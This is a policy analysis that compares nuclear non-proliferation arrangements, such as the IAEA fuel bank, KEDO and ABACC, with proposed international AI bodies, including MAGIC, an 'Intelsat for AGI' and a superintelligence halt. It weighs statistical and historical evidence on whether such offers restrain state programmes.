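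The bank works much like a reserve offer, except that the organisation and the uranium already exist. A government can apply to buy fuel at the market price if it has lost its supply for reasons other than an ordinary technical or commercial problem and cannot buy elsewhere. The IAEA must be satisfied that the country has not diverted nuclear material, and the agency's board must not be considering a breach of the country's inspection agreement. Iran, the country that others most wanted to persuade, would not have met these conditions for much of the past two decades, so the bank could not have reassured its government.

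A country can use the bank and keep its own enrichment plant, because the board promised that the bank would not be used to restrict countries' rights. Developing countries had feared that richer ones would use it that way. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among the members that abstained despite the promise, but without it the bank might never have won approval.

No country is known to have drawn on the uranium. This alone doesn't make the bank a failure, because it is insurance against commercial suppliers stopping deliveries, and they have usually delivered. No government is known to have given up enrichment because of the bank either. The United Arab Emirates pledged $10 million to it in 2008 and renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but it had no enrichment programme to stop. It also made that commitment before the board had approved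 the bank, and gained access to American nuclear technology in return.

Saudi Arabia has been less willing to make the same promise, even with the fuel bank open. Congressional documents on a draft American agreement listed enrichment as a possible area of cooperation, and Davenport concluded that the kingdom would probably have a path to some form of it, according to The Independent's *Experts warn Saudi Arabia may have uranium enrichment under proposed deal*. The two governments announced a civil nuclear deal in July 2026, which American officials say contains safeguards against proliferation, according to Al-Monitor's *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Emirates' agreement entitles them to terms no less favourable than those the United States gives other non-nuclear states in the region, so they could ask to reopen their own renunciation of enrichment if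 Saudi Arabia obtains it.

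## Statistical studies and comparison across cases

Historians write about the Baruch Plan and KEDO because those offers became famous, but famous offers are a poor sample. A fairer test would compare every state that was offered a joint body with similar states that were not, but nobody appears to have published a dataset that would allow this. Political scientists have counted signed agreements, aid projects, alliances and reactors, which leave records that are easy to code. The Multilateral Force left no such record because no government signed up to it. Offers that diplomats made in conversation and later dropped are even harder to count.

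The closest studies measure things that a joint body might provide, such as technology, training or protection. Two of them appear in a collection introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig, who explain that most of the contributors ask whether states explore, pursue, acquire or possess nuclear weapons. In one widely used version of these categories, a state explores when it seriously considers building a weapon and pursues when it takes an important step towards one, such as a cabinet-level decision. The categories are too coarse to capture most restraint, because a programme that a government delays or shrinks looks the same in the data as one at full speed. North Korea, for example, counts as pursuing a weapon throughout the years when inspectors were watching its frozen reactor.

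### Does civil nuclear help spread the bomb?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. In his account, the assistance leaves behind trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a later bomb easier to build and give it supporters inside the government. Even training or a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". If he is right, joint development bodies and supply consortia are risky, since many of them offer this kind of help.

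The main weakness is that a signed agreement may lead to nothing. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began to build a power reactor. The kind of help may matter too. Matthew Kroenig, who responded to the article in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010), has in his own research linked proliferation much more narrowly to transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs.

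Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to have weapons programmes. This is a concern for anyone designing a joint body, because the link appeared even though the IAEA also carries out inspections. But governments apply for this aid, and one that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with uranium or plutonium. An existing interest in weapons may therefore explain both the aid and the weapons programmes.

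Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements. He followed countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and recorded when each began to pursue a weapon:

| Countries compared | Annual chance of starting to pursue a weapon |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| Neither | 0.20% |

Neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. Miller then ran nine regressions, with three measures of nuclear energy and different sets of controls. Energy programmes were associated with a lower risk in seven, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. In one regression that adjusted for wealth and industry, an energy programme was associated with 40 per cent higher odds of pursuing a weapon, and industrial capacity with odds about seven times as high.

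The weakness here is the small number of events. Miller's percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with a reactor operating or under construction, so one country can change the result. In the simplest model, energy programmes appeared to raise the risk of a weapons programme, with a p-value of 0.09. Excluding Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, raised the p-value to 0.26.

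KEDO matters just as much for Miller's other question, whether energy programmes help states that want a bomb to get one. He counts North Korea as having no energy programme because KEDO had stopped building its reactors before the country's first nuclear test. On that basis, four of the nine states with energy programmes got a bomb, as did three of the eight without. If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, the success rates become 50 per cent for states with programmes and 29 per cent for those without.

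Miller gives two reasons for the weak link, which are useful whatever the true size of the effect. Reactors attract intelligence agencies and inspectors, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members require inspections as a condition of export. A supply consortium could restrain a state through the same dependence. But a government determined to build a bomb can avoid this dependence by working in secret without an energy programme, as Israel did and as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

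Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may "subtly but seriously hamper" the growth of developing countries' ability to build weapons. If so, the same help could make a bomb less likely in a poor country with weak institutions and more likely in a better organised one. An average across all countries would not show either effect.

### How a useful offer can look harmful

All these studies must account for selection, because sponsors have the most reason to offer a joint body to the states they think most likely to build a weapon.

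In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 badly want a bomb and 80 have little interest. Without intervention, 50 per cent of the keen states and 5 per cent of the others would start a programme. A sponsor offers a joint body to 16 of the keen states, which cuts those states' chance of starting a programme from 50 to 25 per cent.

- Of the 16 states with an offer, 4 start a programme, which is 25 per cent.
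- Of the 84 states without one, 6 start a programme (2 of the remaining 4 keen states and 4 of the other 80), which is about 7 per cent.

The offer prevented four programmes, but a researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that it more than tripled the risk. The researcher should instead compare keen states that received an offer with keen states that did not. Nobody can observe keenness directly, so researchers use proxies such as rivalries, past military disputes and industrial capacity. Even with a perfect measure, there would be only four keen states without an offer, so few that a halved risk would be hard to distinguish from chance.

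Civil nuclear trade provides direct evidence of this problem. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. Suppliers also favoured allies and countries with which they shared an enemy, and a country with a dangerous enemy has a reason to want nuclear weapons whether or not it receives a reactor.

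Fuhrmann takes these patterns as evidence that suppliers put strategy ahead of non-proliferation, and in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) he found very little support for the rival view that non-proliferation norms guide them. Krige and Sarkar (2018), in *US technological collaboration for nonproliferation*, give a different reason why help might go to risky states. Using archives on American policy towards Israel and Egypt, India, and West Germany, they argue that Washington often provided technology in order to stall a weapons programme, as in the invented example. The help covered reactors and space programmes, according to Boston University's *Sarkar Publishes Journal Article on U.S. Nonproliferation Policy*.

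Krige and Sarkar's evidence is a strong objection to inferring cause from a simple correlation, but much weaker evidence that the help worked. Israel and India built nuclear weapons anyway. Egypt and West Germany did not, but West Germany also had American troops and an American security guarantee. Krige and Sarkar add that American technological dominance made the policy feasible, so a sponsor with a smaller lead might not be able to repeat it.

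Selection can also make an offer look effective when it has no effect, because a sponsor that wants a quick success may approach states that were going to give up their plans anyway. The United Arab Emirates, for example, gave up uranium enrichment when it had not built any enrichment plants.

### Protection as the rival explanation

Security guarantees seem to have a better record than technology. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical comparison of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees made the states receiving them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Narang found that states whose alliances with a nuclear power were more precise and institutionalised spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue a bomb.

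The main difficulty is again that protectors choose whom to protect and rarely offer protection by itself. South Korea started a weapons programme in the 1970s although it was already an American ally with American troops on its soil. The United States then helped stop it from buying reprocessing technology. The outcome is consistent with a guarantee that worked, but also with one that failed until the protector applied pressure.

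A security guarantee may sometimes increase an ally's demand for nuclear weapons. According to *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, an ally that fully believes the guarantee may fear that its protector will drag it into a nuclear war, and may seek its own forces for some independence. By contrast, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) holds that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee decide that the bomb is essential to their security. On that view, a joint body could have done little for the Soviet Union in 1946, and would matter to a weak state mainly if it came with a guarantee, as the Multilateral Force partly did and a fuel consortium does not.

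### The cases side by side

The statistics cover offers of joint bodies only indirectly, so most of the evidence has to come from the historical cases. The table shows how each offer did on four tests of restraint: whether the target state had a programme or plans, whether these changed, what the state's own records show, and whether the programme or plans were later revived.

The remaining columns cover six conditions that might make an offer work: whether it met the target state's need, whether the target believed it, whether it came before the programme had momentum, whether refusal carried a penalty, whether outsiders could have seen compliance, and whether another arrangement was available when the offer failed. A question mark means the evidence is missing or closed, and a dash means the question does not arise.

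| Offer and target | Had programme | Changed | Records | Revived | Need | Belief | Early | Penalty | Visible | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic partnership, Britain | yes | yes | ? | partly | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Baruch Plan, Soviet Union | yes | no | no | – | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| European Defence Community, West German army | partly | partly | no | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
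| Euratom, French bomb | yes | no | – | – | no | partly | partly | no | no | – |
| Multilateral Force, West German bomb | no | – | no | no | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ELDO, French missiles | yes | no | – | – | no | partly | no | partly | no | yes |
| Intelsat, European satellites and rocket | partly | no | reverse | – | no | partly | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Urenco, West German enrichment | yes | yes | ? | – | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | – |
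| Eurodif, Iranian enrichment | no | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | no | – | no |
| Shared missile defence, Soviet missiles | yes | no | ? | – | partly | no | no | partly | ? | yes |
| KEDO, North Korean plutonium | yes | yes | ? | yes | partly | partly | no | yes | partly | no |
| Joint company in Russia, Iranian enrichment | yes | no | – | – | no | no | no | yes | partly | late |
| Gulf consortium, Iranian enrichment | yes | no | – | – | partly | no | no | yes | partly | no |

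The table omits the IAEA fuel bank, which has no single target, and France's nuclear offer to its neighbours, which is too recent to judge. "Reverse" for Intelsat means that European governments cited American launch conditions as a reason to build their own rocket. Many other entries are judgements that a historian could dispute.

No case passes all four tests. The records column has the most gaps, because the states that changed course either have closed archives or left papers that do not settle the point. KEDO comes closest, but the other inducements and the threat of war changed at about the same time as its offer.

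Eleven of the thirteen targets had a programme to restrain, and four of these programmes changed at least partly after the offer: Britain's wartime project, the West German army, West German enrichment and North Korean plutonium. In all four cases, the offer met some of the target's need and the target had some reason to believe it. None of the seven failed offers met both conditions. Reagan's offer to share missile defence addressed the Soviet fear of an American shield, but Gorbachev did not believe it. European governments knew that Intelsat worked, but it did not give their industries the satellite-building work they wanted.

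That pattern looks stronger than the evidence warrants, because it is easy to decide after the event that a state which accepted an offer must have believed it, and that a state which refused must have needed something else. A fair test would need someone to judge both conditions from papers written before the target state replied, without knowing its reply. The European Defence Community is also a doubtful success, because the delay in German rearmament came mostly from France withholding its consent.

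Timing was less closely linked to outcomes. Of the four clearly early offers to a state with a programme or plans for one, all but Intelsat were followed by some change. Among the later offers, only KEDO, made to North Korea, was followed by any, so an early offer was neither sufficient nor necessary for change. North Korea could keep its old reactor and spent fuel for years, so it gave up less at the start than Iran would have under the Russian plan of 2006.

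Penalties do not separate successes from failures. Britain set its project aside in wartime without any threat from Washington. Iran refused the Russian proposal while facing referral to the Security Council, and the Gulf proposal while facing the danger of attack. North Korea's freeze came under a serious threat of force, as Bas and Coe's theory of late bargains would predict, but so did Iran's refusals in 2025 and 2026.

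In all four cases of change, outsiders could have checked compliance at least partly. CNA similarly found, from three cases of nuclear cooperation between great powers, that cooperation was more likely to last when cheating was hard to conceal. It also found that policymakers needed long time horizons and had to regard relative gains as unimportant. But the prospect of inspection can also deter a state from accepting an offer. The Baruch Plan would have opened Soviet plants to more thorough inspection than any other offer in the table, and Soviet leaders feared it partly for that reason.

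A fallback may limit the damage when an offer fails, though it cannot explain why an offer succeeds. West Germany could fall back on NATO, and later on NATO's nuclear planning group, and did not build a bomb. Britain and North Korea had no comparable arrangement, and both built one. But West Germany also had American protection throughout, so Bleek and Lorber's finding would predict the same result with or without the planning group.

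The comparison can prove very little, because six conditions, each either present or absent, allow 64 combinations, and only eleven cases had a programme to restrain. Suppose that each condition were present in six of the eleven cases and unrelated to the outcome. The chance that a given condition would cover all four cases of change is 15 in 330, or about 4.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of six independent conditions would do so is about 24 per cent. The cases are not independent either. West Germany and Iran each account for three of the thirteen rows, and the United States sponsored or supported most of the offers.

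### Two rivals that built their own inspectorate

Argentina and Brazil created an oversight body without an outside sponsor. Under military governments, both countries developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection and refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. Miller counts both as having pursued a weapon but notes that scholars dispute whether Argentina ever intended to acquire one. Some Brazilian officers saw no use for a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

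The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil had been easing for a decade before their joint nuclear inspection agency existed. The two governments settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. Civilians returned to power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and their presidents later visited each other's enrichment plants. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug, apparently for nuclear tests.

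In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The two countries brought in the IAEA through a further agreement that December.

ABACC cannot have caused the earlier restraint, but it gave each government a way to show that the restraint was real. It also avoided several problems that made outside offers fail. Argentina and Brazil opened their plants to each other on equal terms, so neither had to take the first risk or rely on a richer sponsor's promise. If one country shut out the other's inspectors, the second could immediately do the same. Neither had to give up enrichment, which Iran refused to do in 2006 and 2025.

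Outsiders still had some influence. Miller records that the United States opposed West Germany's sale of sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil in the 1970s and secured at least tighter inspections. Resentment of such pressure may also have helped bring Argentina and Brazil together. A contributor to a Belfer Center collection on non-proliferation says they moved from rivalry to cooperation because they shared a hostility to the NPT. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

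The agency has not reduced Argentina's or Brazil's latent ability to build nuclear weapons, since both kept their enrichment technology and Brazil is developing a reactor for a nuclear-powered submarine. Rivals that still fear each other would find the arrangement hard to copy, because Argentina and Brazil had lost most of their reasons for wanting a bomb before they let each other's inspectors in.

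## Designs for joint AI bodies and what they offer

Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other's nuclear plants after their rivalry had eased, but most designs for joint AI bodies are meant for governments that still compete. None of these bodies exists, so the designs show what a sponsor might offer but not how a target state would respond.

The oldest of the five main designs is a monopoly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners proposed that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. That same month, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a worldwide halt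 led by the United States and China. In January 2026, Forethought published the philosopher William MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed "open global investment", under which private companies would continue to develop AGI but investors worldwide could own shares in them.

| Design | The offer | What a state gives up | Who checks | Cost of refusing |
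|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | To all states: a share of the laboratory's discoveries and profits | Advanced training of its own | Members check each other | No AI chips, or equipment to make them |
| Bridge-power partnership | To mid-sized economies: frontier models under joint control | Money, chips and researchers | Little to check, since few members have frontier programmes | Dependence on foreign models, or weakness without them |
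| Halt on superintelligence | To all states: protection from other states' superintelligence, and supervised use of AI chips | Large training runs and some research | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | No AI chips, sanctions, possibly action to disrupt its work |
| Intelsat for AGI | To Washington: control of a monopoly at shared cost. To its allies: votes and returns. To others: cheap access and a little equity | Frontier training outside the project | Founders hold kill switches and parts of the encrypted model | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
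| Open global investment | To investors everywhere: shares in AGI companies | The price of the shares | Company boards and the host government | Loss of the returns |

### One laboratory and a worldwide ban

MAGIC would have had the sole right to train models with more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Member governments would have ordered cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs and checked that other members did the same. Many countries could have joined the ban, but few would have taken part in the most advanced research, for security reasons. The rest would have received results, which Hausenloy and colleagues expected to be scientific at first, such as medical breakthroughs, because it costs almost nothing to give a discovery to one more country.

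The design quickly became dated. The laboratory was to start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and build more capable ones only once it could prove the first models safe. By 2025, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, developers had trained DeepSeek-R1 with four times as much computation as MAGIC's limit and gpt-oss-120B with five times as much, and anyone can download both. Hausenloy and colleagues planned to lower the limit as algorithms improved, but that would not remove the copies people already had. They also did not address whether governments would agree to a ban, and suggested only that the United States and a few other countries might start with national bans.

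Other designers would reserve some development for a joint laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge in which the laboratory would train models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. This ceiling might make it easier for a state to give up its own programme, because it limits how far the laboratory could get ahead of anyone outside it.

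### A majority for Washington

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would also monopolise frontier training, but he designed it to suit the United States, the country that could most easily refuse to join. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent of the equity between them. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any of these decisions, but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

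Some of the partners would agree on terms among themselves before approaching Washington. They could offer to share the cost, supply engineers and give the project first claim on advanced chips. They could also threaten to build a rival, sell chipmaking equipment to China, close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on it. MacAskill suggests that these threats might not have to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

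For the same reason, the plan would do little to restrain the United States. American companies would stop training frontier models for themselves, but the project would hire one or more of them to do it. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development. In return, he wants the developer to be far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments. There would be fewer frontier programmes, but the remaining one would be larger, and a rival outside the project might see no restraint at all.

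MacAskill's plan would let China buy its way in later but not be a founder, because he assumes the United States would object. If China stopped frontier training without joining, it could trade in AI products and would receive a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get a share of the 10 per cent of equity set aside for countries that comply, half of which is divided equally and half by population. If every country complied, China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the project's equity. China seems unlikely to close its frontier programmes on those terms unless it badly needed the trade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a similar criticism of the Baruch Plan: Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance, and rivals are unlikely to find an AI plan of that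 kind fair either.

MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress, expects many of its details to be wrong and does not currently intend to develop it further. He thinks it is more likely to succeed if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve itself very rapidly, but he thinks they are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, governments would encourage foreigners to buy shares in AGI companies, and the host country would make it harder for itself to seize them. This would need no new international organisation. If foreign investors profited from American success, their governments might have less reason to fear it. But dividends would not protect a country from a rival's AI-designed weapons, and a government that owned shares could still continue its own programme. Its shares would also depend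 on the host country's laws, as Iran's stake in Eurodif did.

### A partnership of bridge powers

The Oxford-led blueprint is an offer that mid-sized economies would make to each other. In its account, a country without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese models, whose owners can cut off access, or use less AI and fall behind. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, which few of these countries could afford alone.

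Together, the members would have more chips and researchers than any of them has alone. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, although the partnership would have to persuade many of them to move. According to the initiative, members could not match American spending in the short term, but they might come close to the frontier with better methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did on a smaller budget.

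A member might drop plans for a national AI champion in favour of the partnership, which would count as restraint. But according to the blueprint, such champions would stay behind the frontier anyway, so the partnership would mostly replace programmes that rivals had little reason to fear.

### A halt with a joint project at the end

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They think companies are likely to build it before anyone knows how to control it, and that it could cause human extinction. They therefore mainly offer a state the assurance that nobody else will build it either.

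The draft would stop all training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

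The United States would have to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks. They estimate that if it paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The proposal leaves open the conditions for ending the halt, but mentions a long record of success in making AI safe and the creation of a joint AI project under global monitoring. That project would be an offer held in reserve, and states would accept the halt partly because they expected a share in what came after it.

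Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a halt might end. He assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training and raise the cap in steps as they meet certain conditions. One advantage of a joint project as a condition is that everyone can see whether it exists. But its existence would be only indirect evidence that AI has become safer, and the project would still have to decide when to go ahead. It would also need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and governments might hesitate to create an organisation that could become more powerful than they are.

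The larger problem arises if the agreement names a state that must join the project before the halt can end. Finke writes that this state would have "considerable influence" over keeping the halt in force. In practice this could amount to a veto. A country that was behind might refuse to join while it built up its computing power, and one that was ahead might stay out to preserve its lead. Either could also demand a larger share in return for joining. The other states would then think the project less likely to happen and have less reason to wait.

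Finke recommends a different way to end the halt. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to complete a frontier data centre. No state could then prolong the halt by refusing to join a project, but a state that wanted to resume racing could block agreement on the conditions and wait for the five years to pass.

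### Would a joint project end a race?

Supporters of a joint AI project can argue for it in three steps:

1. States race because they fear that a rival will develop powerful AI first and shut them out.
2. A place in a joint body removes that fear.
3. Members can see that the others have stopped their own programmes.

If all of this is true, no member has a reason to carry on alone.

The claim about fear has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible governments to cut corners on safety. But governments also race to dominate, and companies race for profit. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they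 note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

If Rendall and colleagues are right, China may have no race to give up. But they also warn that China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was, so a supporter could reply that an early offer could still prevent a race. That is plausible, but as hard to prove as the claim that the Multilateral Force prevented a German bomb. The mid-sized economies have the clearest reason to fear exclusion, but they also have the least AI development to restrain.

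Members of a joint project might still fear that a host country would seize its data centres. If superintelligence gave its owner overwhelming power, nobody could punish the host for doing so. Under MacAskill's plan, half of the data centres would be in the United States. To prevent a seizure, he proposes giving the founders kill switches and dividing the encrypted model among them.

These are stronger protections than Eurodif gave its foreign shareholders, but they could create new fears. A government could use its kill switch in an unrelated quarrel. Any six founders could unlock the model, and there are eight besides the United States, so an American president might also worry about being excluded. MacAskill proposes dividing the model only if that is technically feasible.

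It may be difficult to tell whether members have stopped their own AI programmes. Inspectors can watch a data centre they know about but may miss a hidden one, as North Korea built up its enrichment programme while inspectors were watching its reactor. A member could also keep a small team at home to study the joint project's methods and prepare to restart.

Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research that would be restricted. Governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. As in the models of AI races, whether such checks would be enough depends on whether governments fear catastrophe more than they want to win.

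The argument also assumes that a state will not both join the project and continue its own programme, as France did with rockets. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI both deal with this by banning training outside the project. But then most of the restraint may come from the ban and the threat to cut off chips or trade. The joint project might still add to the restraint, to the extent that it made the ban acceptable to states that would otherwise reject it.

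### Inspectors before a laboratory

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty without a joint laboratory. National AI safety institutes, several of which already exist, would form a network to oversee audits of models above a computing threshold, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

A joint laboratory could distract from inspection. Every plan to give one a monopoly on training frontier models needs inspectors anyway, to check that nobody is training them elsewhere. Governments would also have to negotiate the laboratory's site, voting rules and division of profits. It might hire scarce experts whom inspectors need, and members might cite their contributions as evidence of good behaviour. The Multilateral Force's supporters argued about crews and vetoes for years, whereas NATO's consultation committee first met about six months after McNamara proposed it.

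Inspection alone arguably offers a target state little in return for what the state gives up. Inspectors also lack reliable safety tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. A ban on all frontier training outside the joint body would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would only have to establish that a large training run had taken place. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed international ownership of dangerous plants for much the same reason.

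But Scher and colleagues propose a ban of that kind without a laboratory. The laboratory adds a reward, which governments could promise at the start and deliver once inspection worked. They would still need to make the promise believable, perhaps by agreeing on shares and votes in advance. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans failed. Governments could begin it without settling who would own a frontier model, although it would not by itself stop anyone's programme.

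### The danger of another competitor

A successful partnership of bridge powers could make the race more dangerous by adding a competitor. Rendall and colleagues warn that when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may determine what happens to everyone, and each new programme adds another judgement that could be wrong. The United States or China might also speed up in response.

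The partnership's supporters expect it to focus on reliable systems, which they believe industry wants and existing developers do not adequately supply. They also call its models "valuable cards" in future negotiations over AI. MacAskill's "Airbus for AGI" would also be a bargaining card, but he hopes the threat to build it would be enough.

A partnership's programme is hard to use as a bargaining threat, because one that stayed far behind would give Washington little reason to bargain, while one that caught up would have engineers, suppliers and politicians who wanted to keep it. European governments built Ariane partly because they doubted American promises to launch their satellites, and they did not give it up when Washington's terms improved. A partnership that intended to bargain would do better to say at the start what it would accept in exchange for its programme and to set a date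 for a decision. Otherwise outsiders would have good reason to see it as one more competitor.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The US government owned the bomb that it offered to give up in 1946, but private companies own most frontier AI, which makes a government's offer on AI less credible. MacAskill tries to win the companies over with larger training budgets and lets them buy non-voting shares. Companies can also lobby against a deal, and Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying that presents China as a rival in a race comes from the technology industry. Only Bostrom's model benefits from private ownership, because investors can buy shares without waiting for a treaty.

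Software is also easy to copy, which makes a joint body's benefits cheaper to share. One more country can use an existing model, whereas a reactor project would have to build another reactor. But a member could also leave with a copy of the model.

Freely available models also make staying out of a joint body more attractive to a state. The blueprint estimates that some of them are only about three months behind the best closed models, although it expects security agencies to stop the release of more dangerous models. A joint body would have to offer something better than what a state could download. Easy copying probably hurts offers of joint development more than it helps them.

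Inspectors can count chips, but chips are harder to find than uranium because they do not emit radiation. A chip training a forbidden model also looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Counting can still help, as Scher and colleagues' limit on small clusters shows. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, so nobody could practically hide a training run of that size on one such cluster. The same chips would need only about two weeks to perform $10^{22}$ operations, the point at which monitoring begins.

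Chips can be counted, which helps an offer that includes a ban, provided that inspectors can enter the large data centres. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by the researcher Mauricio Baker, who argues that checking AI agreements may become no harder than some successful nuclear verification if governments prepare the methods early.

The civil value of AI can make an offer of a joint body more or less attractive, depending on the target state. A country could give up the bomb and keep its power stations, but the same AI model may write software, design drugs and help plan a cyberattack. A sponsor therefore has more to offer, and a country with no models of its own would suffer severely if excluded from AI trade. A leading country, though, would lose much more by halting AI development than by giving up a weapon. Its refusal would also reveal less about its intentions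 than Iran's refusal of reactor fuel did, since any government could plausibly say it wanted the economic benefits.

Governments agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima, which weakens offers that rely on fear of catastrophe, including the proposed halt. A serious accident could bring them closer to agreement, and MacAskill wants a detailed plan ready in case some event suddenly makes politicians more willing to act.

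Fast progress mostly hurts joint AI bodies, because a design can be out of date before governments have finished negotiating it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of $10^{22}$ FLOP could produce what now takes $10^{24}$, and it would escape monitoring unless governments had lowered the threshold. This is why they would also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than computing power. A reserve offer would lose its appeal faster too, since a state that waits a year falls further behind when its rivals are improving quickly. But fast progress also makes short delays more valuable. MacAskill thinks that the ability to pause for even a few months could be "hugely valuable" once AI was rapidly improving itself. A joint AI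 body might therefore be worth having even if it lasted for much less time than KEDO did.

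## AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026: what was offered and what states did

Since 2023, governments and companies have made many proposals about frontier AI, mostly for talks, shared tests or exchanges of information. No government is known to have offered another a place in a joint AI laboratory in return for stopping its own programme. The offers governments did make still show what states with AI programmes, or plans for them, were willing to sign.

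| Offer | Purpose | Who took part | Limit on a state's own AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025–26 | Assess research and hold talks | Most UN members | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Promote cooperation and governance | 29 countries | None announced |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Explore an oversight body | 20 countries and the European Commission | None |
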